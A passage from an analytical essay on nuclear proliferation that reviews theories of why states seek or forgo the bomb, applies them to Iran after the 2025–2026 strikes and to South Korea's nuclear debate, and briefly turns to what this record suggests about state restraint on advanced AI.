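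Bell's result undermines confident claims that any one factor drives proliferation, but, as he acknowledged, it does not show that threats, coalitions and norms have no effect. A factor that causes proliferation indirectly may correlate only weakly with it, and a foreign threat affects policy only after leaders see it as a threat.

### Poor measures and real causes

Solingen and Malnight accept most of the criticism and think experts already knew it. Their main addition is that statistical studies usually test Solingen's theory with the ratio of trade to national income, but the theory is about whether the governing coalition wants to join the world economy. For example, Park chose export-led growth in 1964, when South Korea traded very little. Rising trade can also strengthen the people it hurts, who may then bring an inward-looking government to power. None of Bell's 31 variables measured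 coalitions directly, so Solingen and Malnight think he did not test the theory.

Trade is a poor stand-in for whether a governing coalition is inward-looking, but a better measure might not help Solingen's theory. Park sought a bomb while promoting exports, so a better measure would count him as evidence against the theory, whereas the trade ratio might not. Researchers would also have to code the coalitions of well over a hundred countries without knowing what each did about nuclear weapons, because knowing that a government wanted a bomb could lead them to judge it inward-looking.

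They also doubt that there are enough cases. Dividing ten acquisitions into thousands of country-years adds rows of data but no independent decisions, because what Libya did in 1985, for example, depended heavily on what it had done in 1984. They suggest Bayesian models, which adjust a stated initial degree of belief as evidence comes in and would at least show how little the data had changed it. They also suggest combining statistics with close comparison of cases, though they admit that few scholars do this.

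### Newer work

Jeffrey Kaplow addressed the criticism of constant effects in *The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation* (2024). He fitted models to data from one span of years, tested how well they predicted behaviour in other periods, and repeated this for successive spans. The causes of proliferation seem to have changed since 1945, a period in which nuclear technology became easier to obtain and the NPT came into being. This may partly explain why Bell's variables predicted so badly, since a model fitted to the whole period averages over these changes. But each span contains even fewer programmes than the full record, which makes it harder to tell a real change from the peculiarities of two or three countries.

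*A Quantitative Risk Assessment for the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, a 2024 thesis by Crevar, rates the current risk that each non-nuclear country will start a programme. Countries with fissile material, delivery systems and advanced technology receive the highest ratings, so the result is close to a ranking by latency. Crevar warns that the public data are very uncertain and that the model cannot predict whether a country will build a bomb.

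Kaplow has also tested whether governments' willingness to comply with the NPT depends on what other members do. In a 2022 article using data from 1968 to 2010, he found that members were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons when there had been more violations in recent years. This pattern is closer to a bargain, in which each state complies as long as the others do, than to a norm. The data end before Gaddafi's overthrow, Russia's invasions of Ukraine and the bombing of Iran's safeguarded facilities, so the study cannot show whether those events changed members' behavior.

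## The security explanation rebuilt around allies and adversaries, since 2014

An ally's protection makes nuclear weapons less necessary, but it can also shield a state from attack while the state builds them. If both effects are strong, they may offset each other in a statistical model, making alliances appear to barely matter. In 2014, the Yale political scientists Monteiro and Debs based a new version of the security explanation on these two effects, which they expanded two years later in *Nuclear Politics*. Earlier versions dealt mainly with the state that might want a bomb. Theirs adds the adversaries that might attack its nuclear plants and the allies that might defend or abandon it.

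### Willingness and opportunity

In this theory, a state acquires the bomb only if it has both the willingness and the opportunity. It is willing if the security it would gain is worth more than the programme costs. It has the opportunity if a preventive strike would be worse for its adversaries than accepting the bomb. If a strike would be better for them, they can credibly threaten one, even without saying so. The state then either gives up the programme or continues in secret and risks being bombed.

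A grave threat makes a state more willing to seek nuclear weapons. Debs and Monteiro think most countries never tried to get the bomb because they never faced a serious enough threat. They quote Admiral Maximiano da Fonseca, Brazil's navy minister from 1979 to 1984: "Building an atomic bomb here would be stupid. We have no threats."

Conventional military strength has two opposite effects on whether a state gets nuclear weapons. A state with a strong army needs them less, but an adversary would also suffer more if it attacked to stop the state from building them. A weak state has the most to gain from nuclear weapons and is the easiest to stop. In this theory, it can get them only if a stronger state protects it, even though people often call the bomb the weapon of the weak.

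A protector reduces the threat to a state, and so the state's willingness to build a bomb. It also increases the opportunity to build one, because an attacker might have to fight the protector as well. If the state trusts its protector completely, it has no reason to build a bomb. If it expects the protector to leave one day, or has aims the protector would not fight for, it may still want one and can build it while the protection lasts. Debs and Monteiro see Pakistan in the 1980s this way. It was much weaker than India and had some American protection, but its leaders doubted that the protection would last.

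### A worked example

All the numbers in this simplified version of the theory are invented. A nuclear programme costs any state 20 units, and its adversary would lose 50 if the state got the bomb. For a weak state without a protector, the bomb is worth 80, and a strike would cost the adversary 30. A protector's reliability, r, runs from 0 (no protection) to 1 (certain protection). It reduces the value of the bomb and adds up to 70 to the cost of a strike:

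value of the bomb to a weak state = 80 × (1 − r)

cost of striking a weak state = 30 + 70 × r

A strong state needs the bomb less, so one of its formulas starts from 50 instead of 80. It is also harder to attack, so the other starts from 70 instead of 30.

| Situation | r | Value of the bomb (willing if above 20) | Cost of a strike (opportunity if above 50) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak state alone | 0 | 80 | 30 | Wants the bomb but cannot get it |
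| Weak state, unreliable protector | 0.5 | 40 | 65 | Gets the bomb |
| Weak state, reliable protector | 0.9 | 8 | 93 | Could get the bomb but does not want it |
| Strong state whose protector has carried out a threat to leave | 0 | 50 | 70 | Gets the bomb |

The weak state gets the bomb only if r, the chance that its protector will fight for it, lies between about 0.29 and 0.75. Below that range, the protector is too unlikely to fight to deter a strike, and above it the state feels safe enough without a bomb. A small improvement in a poor guarantee can therefore make the state more likely to get the bomb.

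On the same numbers, threats should work on weak allies. Suppose the weak state with the unreliable protector has started a nuclear programme, and the protector threatens to leave unless the work stops. If the state carries on, it will be alone, and its adversary will then find it worthwhile to bomb the programme. The state does better to stop and keep the protection it has.

A strong ally with an equally unreliable protector values the bomb at 25, so it too is willing to build one. But if the protector leaves, the bomb's value to this state rises to 50, and a strike would still hurt the adversary more than accepting the bomb would, so a threat to leave gives the ally no reason to stop. The protector has to offer a better guarantee, and raising r from 0.5 to just over 0.6 would be enough. Satisfying the weak ally this way would take an r above 0.75. Debs and Monteiro therefore expect the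 United States to threaten its weak allies with abandonment and save new commitments, which are far more burdensome than threats, for strong ones.

The example uses one number for both the adversary's judgement of whether the protector would fight now and the state's judgement of whether the protector will still be there in twenty years. Pakistan's position was dangerous to others because its protector seemed more likely to fight at the time than to still be there twenty years later.

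### The patterns and the awkward cases

Debs and Monteiro find that every state that acquired the bomb believed it faced a grave threat, and that every weak state that did so had a powerful ally. States with such an ally acquired the bomb only when the ally left some of their aims unprotected. Allies' threats to abandon them have stopped weak states from acquiring the bomb, but not strong ones. Since 1989, only North Korea and possibly Pakistan, which probably had its bomb earlier, have joined the nuclear-armed states. Debs and Monteiro attribute the slowdown to American military dominance, which reassured allies and made enemies fear a strike.

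North Korea is a difficult case for the claim about weak states, since it faced both South Korea and the United States. The coding rules that Monteiro and Debs published with their article are based on the side a nuclear power took in the latest relevant crisis. For China and North Korea that crisis was in 1953, eleven years before China had a bomb and 53 years before North Korea tested one. The two countries also have a defence treaty. In their book, Monteiro and Debs call China an unreliable ally and give more weight to the damage North Korea could do to the South with conventional weapons. The conventional threat is the better explanation, but it means that a state can deter a strike by how much it can destroy, even if it is neither stronger than its enemies nor well protected. A general comparison of military power may not capture that.

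Israel is hard to reconcile with the claim about threats. Debs and Monteiro say that American threats of abandonment failed there, which should mean that Israel was strong. But the notes to their 2014 article say that after independence it faced a coalition of neighbours that outmatched its conventional forces. In June 1967, the year in which they date Israel's first bomb, it defeated three of those neighbours in six days. Whether Israel counts as weak or strong depends on whether one compares the size of the forces or looks at the outcome of the war. Debs and Monteiro could also answer that the United States gave Israel little protection in the 1960s and so had little to threaten to withdraw.

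The book attributes South Korea's restraint to renewed American guarantees. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the American threats of 1975 and 1976 and with President Carter's later plan to withdraw ground troops.

France and West Germany belonged to the same alliance and feared the same enemy, but only France built a bomb. Debs and Monteiro explain this partly by the Soviet reaction. The prospect of a German bomb alarmed Moscow so much that Washington feared being dragged into a war, so it pressed West Germany much harder than France, whose bomb both superpowers tolerated. They say France wanted a bomb to gain more freedom from the United States to pursue its wider aims. Sagan used much the same evidence to argue that France wanted prestige. If any aim that a protector does not share can count as a security interest, hardly any case of an ally acquiring nuclear weapons could contradict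 the theory.

The classification of South Africa is also doubtful. Monteiro and Debs name Angola as its only direct adversary, and the United States as its informal ally because South Africa and the United States were on the same side in the Angolan war of 1975–76. But Congress ended American backing during that war. South Africa was strong enough compared with Angola that the theory can explain its opportunity to build nuclear weapons without an American ally. It is harder to see how Angola, even with Soviet arms and Cuban troops, posed the grave threat that the theory requires.

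### Whether threat and reliability can be measured

Monteiro and Debs identify a state's adversaries by searching histories and documents for countries that its government saw as threats "that could warrant the acquisition of nuclear weapons". Relying on the government's view makes sense because leaders act on the dangers they perceive. But governments that built a bomb usually left papers explaining which enemy it was for, while those that never considered one had no need to write such papers. Researchers are therefore more likely to find a grave threat where they already know there was a programme.

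The method sometimes identifies no adversary, as with Argentina and Romania. Romania, an NPT member, began illegal plutonium research in 1985 under the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu and separated about 100 milligrams. It never came close to a bomb, so its case does not contradict a theory of which states acquire one, but the theory does not explain why Ceaușescu started the research.

It is easier to establish whether an alliance exists than whether a government trusts it. Sweden and Switzerland were both neutral, both feared the Soviet Union, and, in Monteiro and Debs's coding, both ended their nuclear programmes in 1969. Monteiro and Debs count the United States as Sweden's informal ally because the two countries prepared for American help in a war. They found no such evidence for Switzerland and code it as having no ally. In their theory, Sweden lost its willingness to build nuclear weapons,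 while Switzerland lacked the opportunity because it was weak and had no ally. But Switzerland was almost surrounded by NATO members, so fear of a Soviet air raid on its laboratories seems a far-fetched reason for its restraint.

Troops and weapons stationed abroad are more objective signs of commitment, but the evidence on their effect is mixed. Debs and Monteiro describe one study that found that American troop deployments had no effect on whether allies sought the bomb. Fear of troop withdrawals, however, clearly influenced South Korea and Taiwan. Private documents that officials wrote before they decided are better evidence.

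Even private doubts can be misleading when an ally wants something. *Threatening Proliferation* (Volpe 2018) describes how American intelligence agencies noticed in 1975 that several allies had used the threat of building nuclear weapons to bargain with Washington. Australia, Italy, West Germany and South Korea wanted more military help or firmer commitments, and Japan wanted Okinawa back. A government seeking such concessions has good reason to look as if it might build a bomb, even if it never intended to. If the United States then improves its guarantee and the ally builds no bomb, the guarantee will seem to have prevented one.

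A fairer test would apply the theory to cases whose outcome nobody knows yet. Dalton (2026) observes that many of the states most likely to seek nuclear weapons today are under American protection, and lists Germany, Japan and Poland among those where some public debate has begun. If Debs and Monteiro are right, American threats to withdraw protection should have little effect on an ally that could defend itself while it built a bomb. Scholars would have to decide which of these allies are strong enough to do that before they know which ones build a bomb.

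### What ends a programme

Debs and Monteiro say that a state abandons its pursuit of the bomb only when its security environment changes. Libya fits this quite well. By their account, a Libyan review in 1990–91 concluded that an American attack had become more likely now that the Soviet Union no longer restrained the United States. Over the next decade, Libya tried several times to trade its programme for normal relations. Ukraine also fits, since it was weaker than Russia and had no protector, though it is not among the cases in their book because it inherited its warheads.

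In other cases the theory explains only part of the outcome. If Brazil never faced a serious threat, it had no reason to build a bomb in either 1985 or 1990, yet it accepted mutual inspections only in 1990, under a new president. The settlement in Angola made South Africa's bombs less useful, but it does not explain why de Klerk destroyed them instead of storing them.

Leaders also start programmes that, under this theory, they cannot finish. Iraq and Libya were weak and had no dependable protector, yet each tried for decades to get the bomb. Debs and Monteiro answer that such a state may hope to hide its work until the bomb is ready, though they add that this has never succeeded when a strike was a credible threat. While the balance of power may decide whether a programme can succeed, it does not decide how long a ruler will pursue it. Rulers differ in their willingness to gamble on secrecy,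 and the finding that personal dictatorships seek the bomb more often helps explain this variation.

### Sanctions and the states that never start

Nicholas Miller argued in 2014 that the threat of sanctions deters governments that depend on American trade, aid or protection from starting nuclear weapons programmes. In his account, only governments with little to lose go ahead, so the United States ends up imposing sanctions on those least likely to give in. Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Pakistan all continued their programmes for years under sanctions, but he argued that these are the wrong cases to judge sanctions by, because they leave out the governments that were deterred.

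An example with invented numbers shows how large this distortion could be. Twenty governments would like a bomb. Sixteen of them depend on the United States and never start, because they expect sanctions. The other four start and face sanctions, which stop one of them. The success rate is 25 per cent (one in four) if only imposed sanctions are counted, but 85 per cent (17 of 20) if the governments that never started are included.

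The threat of sanctions deters governments only if they expect it to be carried out, and Miller dates this expectation to the late 1970s. In 1976 and 1977 Congress passed laws cutting off aid to countries that traded in enrichment or reprocessing technology without accepting certain controls, and the United States began to impose sanctions regularly. South Korea and Taiwan had started their nuclear weapons programmes before then. Miller compared countries from 1950 to 2000 and found that those dependent on the United States became less likely to start programmes once the threat was credible. He concludes that mainly isolated governments have sought the bomb since then.

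Miller persuasively explains why the visible record of sanctions looks so bad. It is harder to show how many governments sanctions deterred, because those that never started a nuclear programme left little evidence that they wanted one. The countries that depended most on the United States also tended to have its protection and the kind of open economy that Solingen thinks discourages a nuclear programme. The change over time helps to separate these causes, since American alliances were much older than the sanctions laws. But the NPT and tighter export controls also date from the 1970s, so Miller's comparison cannot show that sanctions caused the whole change.

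Miller's argument resembles Debs and Monteiro's claim that a credible threat of force rarely has to be carried out. Both arguments imply that failures are easier to see than successes. Someone who accepts either one may also be tempted to count every country without a bomb as a success.

### Iran and preventive force

Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007. Syria never rebuilt its reactor. In Iraq, according to Braut-Hegghammer, the attack turned a hesitant effort into a larger and more determined secret programme, which ended only after the 1991 war. In the theory's terms, a strike temporarily removes a state's opportunity to build nuclear weapons, but also confirms the threat and so makes the state more willing to build them. The attacker may have to strike again whenever the state rebuilds.

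An adversary that would lose little by striking is also more likely to attack a state that would not have built a bomb. If it is unsure whether the state will build one, it has to multiply the loss it expects from a bomb by the chance that the state will. With the earlier invented loss of 50, a strike that brings a loss of 30 is worthwhile only if that chance exceeds 60 per cent. If the strike brings a loss of 10, the chance need only exceed 20 per cent. Debs and Monteiro warn that American dominance therefore makes mistaken wars more likely, and they cite the invasion of Iraq in 2003, when Iraq had no nuclear weapons programme.

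Iran is the clearest current test of Monteiro and Debs's theory. They classified it as facing Israel and the United States without an ally, which should mean that it either gives way or is attacked, and both have happened. In 2015 it accepted limits on enrichment in return for sanctions relief. The United States left that agreement in 2018, and Iran later began enriching uranium to 60 per cent. In March 2025 American intelligence agencies still judged that it was not building a weapon.

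On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations, and Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day, and the United States later joined. The twelve-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). On 28 February 2026 Israel and the United States attacked again, killing the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and other senior officials. The targets included Revolutionary Guard command posts, air defences, missile sites and airfields, according to Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, an Associated Press report.

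The strikes have clearly set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium, and there is no public evidence that it has built a bomb. So far this supports the claim that a weak state without a protector cannot get the bomb. But nobody outside Iran can say how much of the programme is left. The IAEA's last figure for Iran's most highly enriched uranium was 440.9 kg at 60 per cent. Its guidelines call for checking such material every month, but its inspectors have been unable to do so since the June 2025 attack.

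A rough calculation shows why this stock matters:

440.9 kg × 0.60 = about 265 kg of uranium-235

The IAEA treats 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb. By that measure, Iran's stock contains enough for about ten, as the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, has also said. Iran would probably want to enrich it further first, to about 90 per cent. That would require working centrifuges, but far fewer than starting from natural uranium, because most of the enrichment work is already done.

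The bombing also weakened one of the theory's assumptions. In 2016 Debs and Monteiro thought it highly improbable that a state could build a bomb unnoticed, given modern surveillance and inspections. Since the bombing, Iran has refused to let inspectors return to the sites that were hit. In a confidential report of 13 November 2026, the IAEA said it did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. The agency has inspected only the Bushehr power station since June 2025, most recently in September. Israeli and American intelligence services may know much more, but they now have to find any secret work without the inspectors' help.

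Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while President Trump was threatening further attacks, but that it was firmly committed to resuming full safeguards when conditions allowed. On 7 December, *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, reported that the country's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, expected Iranian experts to rebuild the damaged installations. Iran may be hedging, preparing to build a bomb or withholding cooperation as a bargaining chip, and all three would look much the same from outside.

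Iran is still a member of the NPT. In September 2026 the IAEA's board voted to report it to the UN Security Council, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026) reports that members of parliament submitted a bill to leave the treaty the same month. By November several such bills were awaiting a decision from the leadership, according to RIA Novosti's *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат* (2026). Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) describes an intense argument over nuclear policy, at a time when the American midterm results seemed to have made another full-scale attack less likely.

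The threat to Iran and its lack of a protector help explain why some politicians want to leave the treaty, and possibly why the leadership has not left. The required notice of withdrawal would give Israel and the United States a warning and a justification for attacking again. A government that wanted a bomb and expected a strike would have reason to stay in the treaty for as long as it could keep inspectors out.

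## South Korea under a nuclear-armed North, 2006–2026

Unlike Iran, South Korea has a powerful protector. It also has a hostile neighbour with nuclear weapons. North Korea carried out six nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. According to Cha's *Breaking Bad* (2026), it has also tested more than 200 ballistic missiles since 2005, and in September 2022 it claimed the right to use nuclear weapons pre-emptively. In August 2026 President Trump put the North's arsenal at 57 warheads (Institute for the Study of War, *Korean Peninsula Update, August 26, 2026*). The South Korean government thought it might have as many as 120 (Carnegie Endowment, *Proliferation News August 20, 2026*).

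South Korea has not resumed the weapons programme that began under Park Chung-hee. It has a large nuclear power industry but no enrichment or reprocessing plant. *Preventive Nuclearization* (Kim and Jeong, 2025) cites estimates that South Korea would need two to three years to build even a minimal arsenal. Japan, which already owns plutonium, might need between a few months and two years.

### What each explanation predicts

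If security decides whether a state builds nuclear weapons, a South Korea that trusted the United States less would first ask for firmer promises, then shorten the time it needed to build a bomb, and finally build one. In Debs and Monteiro's terms, it would have the willingness, and its army might give it the opportunity. American threats to leave should therefore work less well than they did on Park. South Koreans who doubt American protection should also want the bomb more than those who trust it.

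Solingen's theory predicts that South Korea, which depends on exports, will forgo nuclear weapons even if US protection weakens. But she makes an exception for countries whose inward-looking neighbours seek the bomb, and South Korea fits it, so her theory could also be consistent with South Korea building one.

The norm-based explanation leads to different predictions depending on how the norm works. If South Koreans believe that nuclear weapons are wrong for a country like theirs, weaker American protection should have little effect on support for a bomb, and a reminder that building one would break the NPT should reduce support even without any mention of a penalty. If they are only conforming to what respected countries do, a Japanese bomb might change more minds than an American withdrawal.

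### Yoon's remark and the Washington Declaration

On 11 January 2023 President Yoon Suk-yeol, a conservative, said that South Korea "could rapidly develop its own nuclear weapons" if the threat from the North kept growing. Cha writes that Yoon broke a taboo. Park had said much the same in 1975, but his condition was the end of American protection.

The United States reassured South Korea and demanded restraint, as Schlesinger had done with Park. In the Washington Declaration of 26 April 2023, the two governments set up a Nuclear Consultative Group to discuss how American nuclear weapons would protect the South. Washington also sought a written commitment that South Korea would remain a non-nuclear member of the NPT. Cha thinks the declaration had two purposes, to deter the North and to prevent a South Korean bomb.

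It is unclear how much the declaration reassured the public. In a 2023 poll that Kim and Jeong analysed, 57.6 per cent of respondents called it an adequate response to the North's nuclear threat and South Korea's security concerns. But the Asan Institute, a research body in Seoul, cites a December 2023 survey which found that confidence in American nuclear protection had fallen by six points to 39.3 per cent, even though an American ballistic-missile submarine had visited South Korea for the first time in forty years.

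In February 2025, Yoon's foreign minister, Cho Tae-yul, said that nuclear armament was "not off the table", according to *Why Japan and South Korea Won’t Go Nuclear* (2026), an article by Cha and Kristi Govella. Yoon lost office that April after trying to impose martial law.

### Lee's submarines

Lee Jae-myung, who became president in June 2025 and leads a party that has traditionally favoured talks with the North, has kept the country non-nuclear. South Korean officials have repeatedly given the threat of sanctions as the reason for this, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik's *民调：逾60%韩国人支持韩国拥有核武器* (2026). In July 2026 Lee's unification minister, Chung Dong-young, said the government still wanted the North to give up its weapons eventually but would no longer demand this first. It would seek a halt to weapons development, and a reduction later. Lee is therefore prepared to live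 beside a nuclear-armed North for some time without a South Korean bomb.

He has also sought nuclear technology that could be useful for a weapons programme. South Korea's project for conventionally armed, nuclear-powered submarines follows from his summit with Trump in October 2025. In May 2026 the government published a plan for at least three submarines, each of about 8,000 tonnes and fuelled with low-enriched uranium. The first should be launched by the mid-2030s.

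South Korea needs American consent to enrich or reprocess material that it obtained under the two countries' nuclear cooperation agreement. In a joint fact sheet of November 2025, the United States supported a process leading to civil enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea. Fifty years earlier, Kissinger had worked for months to stop a pilot reprocessing plant there. The Korea Economic Institute of America's *How the War in Iran Reshapes South Korea and Japan’s Nuclear Strategy* reports that Lee's government is negotiating changes to the agreement so that it can enrich uranium for the submarines. Such ambitions used to be held mainly by conservatives, but politicians in both main camps now share them.

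A government could buy the fuel if it wanted only submarines, but it would prefer its own enrichment plant if it also wanted the option of building nuclear weapons. South Korea also has a commercial reason to enrich uranium, since it imports the fuel for its power reactors. KEI thinks doubts about American protection are part of the unstated motive for latency in both South Korea and Japan. If so, Lee is hedging, whatever his plans for the submarines.

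American voters might tolerate South Korean nuclear-powered submarines more readily than a South Korean bomb. In a survey of 1,207 American adults in August and September 2026, 58 per cent supported the submarine project and 71 per cent opposed a South Korean nuclear weapon (The Korea Times, *Majority of Americans support S. Korea's nuclear-powered submarine project*, 2026).

### The order of 16 August 2026

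On 16 August 2026, the day before the annual US exercise with South Korea began, Trump announced on social media that the United States would scale it back. He said the drills sent a hostile signal to the North's leader, Kim Jong Un, with whom he had a "very good relationship", and complained about their cost and South Korea's lack of support for American efforts against Iran (Davenport, 2026, *Trump Scales Back U.S.-South Korean Military Exercises*). The exercise ended on 21 August, a week early.

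Trump cut a military exercise, apparently without first consulting the South Korean government, according to Michigan Public's *S. Korea stresses US alliance amid confusion over Trump drill cut* (2026). He did not announce a withdrawal of troops. About 28,500 American troops were stationed in the country that spring, when South Korea's defence ministry said the two governments were not discussing a reduction (Lokmat Times' *USFK troop drawdown not under discussion between South Korea, US* (2026)). But the United States had already moved Patriot and THAAD missile defences from South Korea to the Middle East for the war with Iran.

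The South Korean government reacted mildly. It promised to coordinate closely with Washington, and Lee said Trump's friendly relationship with Kim might help revive talks, according to the Washington Examiner's *South Korea praises ‘friendly relationship’ between Trump and Kim Jong Un* (2026). On 18 August he told his cabinet that the country also had to prepare for the worst case, and called a solid alliance with the United States the basis of national security. In 1977, by contrast, South Korean officials began talking openly about a nuclear option within months of Carter's withdrawal plan. Lee prefers to pursue self-reliance by conventional means, and wants South Korea to take over wartime command of its own forces from the United States before his term ends in 2030.

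### What the public wants, and at what price

Polls since 2022 have consistently found that most South Koreans support their country having nuclear weapons, though the size of the majority varies with the question. The table takes the Asan Institute's polls from Asia Business Daily's *64% of Citizens Support 'Independent Nuclear Development'*, the institute's *2026 Asan Annual Poll* (2026) and its paper on the 2025 results. It also includes the poll that Kim and Jeong analysed and Gallup Korea's survey of 1,001 adults, reported in The Korea Times' *65% of S. Koreans support nuclear armament* (2026).

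| Poll | What people were asked about | For (%) | Against (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asan, November 2022 | Developing nuclear weapons independently, in response to the North | 64.3 | 33.3 |
| East Asia Institute, 2023 | Possessing nuclear weapons if the threat from the North's arsenal persists | 58.5 | 34.1 |
| Asan, March 2025 | Acquiring the country's own nuclear weapons | 76.2 | 23.8 |
| Asan, February 2026 | Acquiring the country's own nuclear weapons | 80 | – |
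| Gallup Korea, 25–27 August 2026 | Possessing nuclear weapons independently | 65 | 30 |

Asan and Gallup appear to treat undecided respondents differently, so their polls do not establish that support fell by 15 points between February and August 2026. Asan's 2025 figures add up to 100, so it apparently left undecided people out, while Gallup recorded 5 per cent of respondents as undecided. There is also no matching Gallup poll from just before Trump's order, so the Gallup figure does not show that the order raised support.

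Fear of the North accounts for only part of the demand. Gallup found that 55 per cent of respondents did not think the North might start a war, and 58 per cent of them still wanted a bomb. Support among the 39 per cent who did fear a war must have been between about 70 and 85 per cent to produce the overall total. Asan found more support for a South Korean bomb (80 per cent) than for bringing back American tactical weapons (60.4 per cent), even though American weapons would be available sooner and would not break the NPT. Many South Koreans seem to want control of the weapons, or the status that comes with them, as well as protection.

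Support for nuclear armament falls when pollsters mention possible drawbacks, but by very different amounts. In 2023 the Korea Institute for National Unification (KINU), a state research body, asked about sanctions, the end of the alliance, greater security threats, the expense of the programme, environmental damage and the loss of the country's peaceful image. Support fell from 60 per cent to about 36 or 37 per cent, according to Asia Business Daily's *60% of Citizens Support Nuclear Armament*. In Asan's 2026 poll it fell from 80 to 63 per cent if sanctions followed, and to 52.2 per cent if American troops left. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada describes an earlier poll in which only 11 per cent of respondents moderated their views when asked to consider economic retaliation like China's against South Korean businesses.

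The wording probably explains part of the difference. KINU asked whether nuclear weapons would still be necessary despite the drawbacks, and someone can favour a bomb without thinking it necessary. All three polls also raised the drawbacks right after respondents had given an opinion. Some people dislike contradicting themselves, while others take the follow-up question as a hint to change their answer.

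A survey experiment avoids this problem by giving randomly chosen groups different information and comparing their answers. In a 2025 experiment that Kim and Jeong cite, the prospect of greater national prestige increased support for a bomb. In a 2020 study, Lauren Sukin argued that a very credible American promise can also increase support, because people fear that the United States will drag them into a nuclear war. Kim and Jeong found no such link in the 2023 poll and noted that Sukin's sample contained few older people.

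Neither KINU's nor Asan's list of drawbacks includes breaking the NPT. The closest item is KINU's loss of a peaceful image, which concerns reputation rather than right and wrong. To separate norms from practical concerns, researchers could tell one group that a bomb would break the treaty but bring no sanctions, a second that it would bring sanctions but break no treaty, and a third nothing. If support were much lower in the first group than in the third, that would be good evidence of a norm.

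### Trust in the United States

Kim and Jeong used a logit model to see which opinions were associated with support for a South Korean bomb. People who expected the United States to answer a nuclear attack on the South with nuclear weapons were about 8 percentage points more likely to want one, other things being equal. Those who thought the Washington Declaration adequate were 16 or 17 points more likely to. The security explanation predicts the opposite in both cases. Seeing the North as a current military threat made no clear difference.

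They attribute the result to fear of the future. People who thought the alliance was losing importance as the United States declined were about 8 points more likely to want a bomb, as were those who expected continued instability or worse tension on the peninsula in ten years. By this explanation, South Koreans who trust American protection today may still want to start building a bomb before that protection fades.

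This argument makes sense, but the evidence for it is weak. The question about the alliance did not mention the future, and a single poll cannot show which opinion caused which. A simpler explanation for the puzzle is that someone who believes American nuclear weapons deter the North will probably believe South Korean ones would too.

### The view among officials and experts

Strategic elites, meaning officials, legislators, scholars and business leaders, are much less likely than the public to favour a bomb. CSIS sent a questionnaire to more than 1,000 of them in early 2024, and 175 replied, according to NK News. Cha, who ran the survey, reports that 34 per cent favoured a South Korean bomb, 13 per cent were unsure and the rest were opposed. Opponents mainly cited international condemnation, reputational damage and sanctions, ahead of harm to the alliance.

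Among the opponents, 51 per cent said they would change their minds if the United States proved unreliable, for example by withdrawing its ground troops. If they all did, support would rise to about 61 per cent. In Asan's poll, the public became less favourable when told that American troops would leave. The two results are compatible because Asan presented the withdrawal as a consequence of building the bomb, while the elites were considering a withdrawal that happened before South Korea built one.

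CSIS surveyed elites in South Korea and Japan in a study that ended in October 2025. The Star's *Japan, South Korea not for nuclear weapons* (2026) reports that 75 per cent of the South Koreans and nearly 80 per cent of the Japanese opposed acquiring nuclear weapons or were unsure. South Korean supporters wanted the weapons mainly to deal with the North, while Japanese supporters worried most about the long-term American commitment. About 80 per cent of the Japanese public also opposes acquiring them, so Japan does not have the gap between elite and public opinion that exists in South Korea.

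The survey also suggested that if either South Korea or Japan built a bomb, support for doing the same could rise rapidly in the other, possibly by more than it would after a cut in American troops. This is somewhat hard to explain by security, because a Japanese bomb would threaten South Korea far less than the North's arsenal does, and the United States protects both countries. South Koreans might copy Japan because a respected democracy had made the bomb acceptable, as conformity predicts, or because Japan had shown that the punishment was bearable. They might also not want to be the only country in the region without nuclear weapons. Respondents were answering about a hypothetical event, and people may react differently to a real one.

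### Which predictions have held so far

The government's behaviour fits the first two steps that the security explanation predicts. Yoon obtained a firmer promise, and Lee is seeking technology that would shorten the time needed to build a bomb. Elite opinion fits less well. Cha expected elite support for nuclear weapons to grow enormously if Trump weakened American commitments, but it fell from 34 per cent in early 2024 to about 25 per cent in October 2025, nine months after Trump returned to office. The 2024 sample was small, the mix of respondents may have changed between surveys, and both surveys came before the August order.

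Most South Koreans show little sign of thinking a bomb would be wrong. A majority would like one, and their officials talk about sanctions. The elites' worry about condemnation and the possible effect of a Japanese bomb suggest conformity instead. The evidence also offers some support for Solingen. Conservative and progressive presidents have both held back in a country that depends on exports, and in Kim and Jeong's study people who put economic diplomacy first were 9 to 11 points less likely to want a bomb. The expected consequences of building a bomb probably restrain South Korea more than moral objections do, and the most serious of those consequences still depend on the United States.

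Most of the American protection also remains, so South Korea has not yet faced the situation in which the explanations differ most. Kim said in February that he was open to talks if the United States accepted the North's nuclear status, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Korean Peninsula Update, August 19, 2026* (2026). Trump said in August that he expected to meet Kim by the end of 2026. If Trump accepted Kim's condition, the United States would be agreeing to let the North keep its nuclear weapons while still serving as South Korea's protector.

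## What the nuclear record implies for states and advanced AI

Governments may soon face a similar decision about advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can do most mental work at least as well as capable people, and superintelligence means one that far surpasses them. Writers who expect such systems to upset the balance of power often look to nuclear history. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 such works. They cover the first attempts to control atomic energy, deterrence, treaties and agencies, and the safety rules for nuclear power stations. The review does not discuss the states that worked towards a bomb and stopped, such as Sweden and Argentina.

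Restraint towards AI could mean two very different decisions. A middle power with money and scientists but no leading AI company could decide not to try to build the most advanced systems. The United States or China could stop building them while ahead or close behind. Many states in a position like the middle power's have forgone nuclear weapons, but there is almost no example in the nuclear record of a leader stopping.

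### Lessons from treaties

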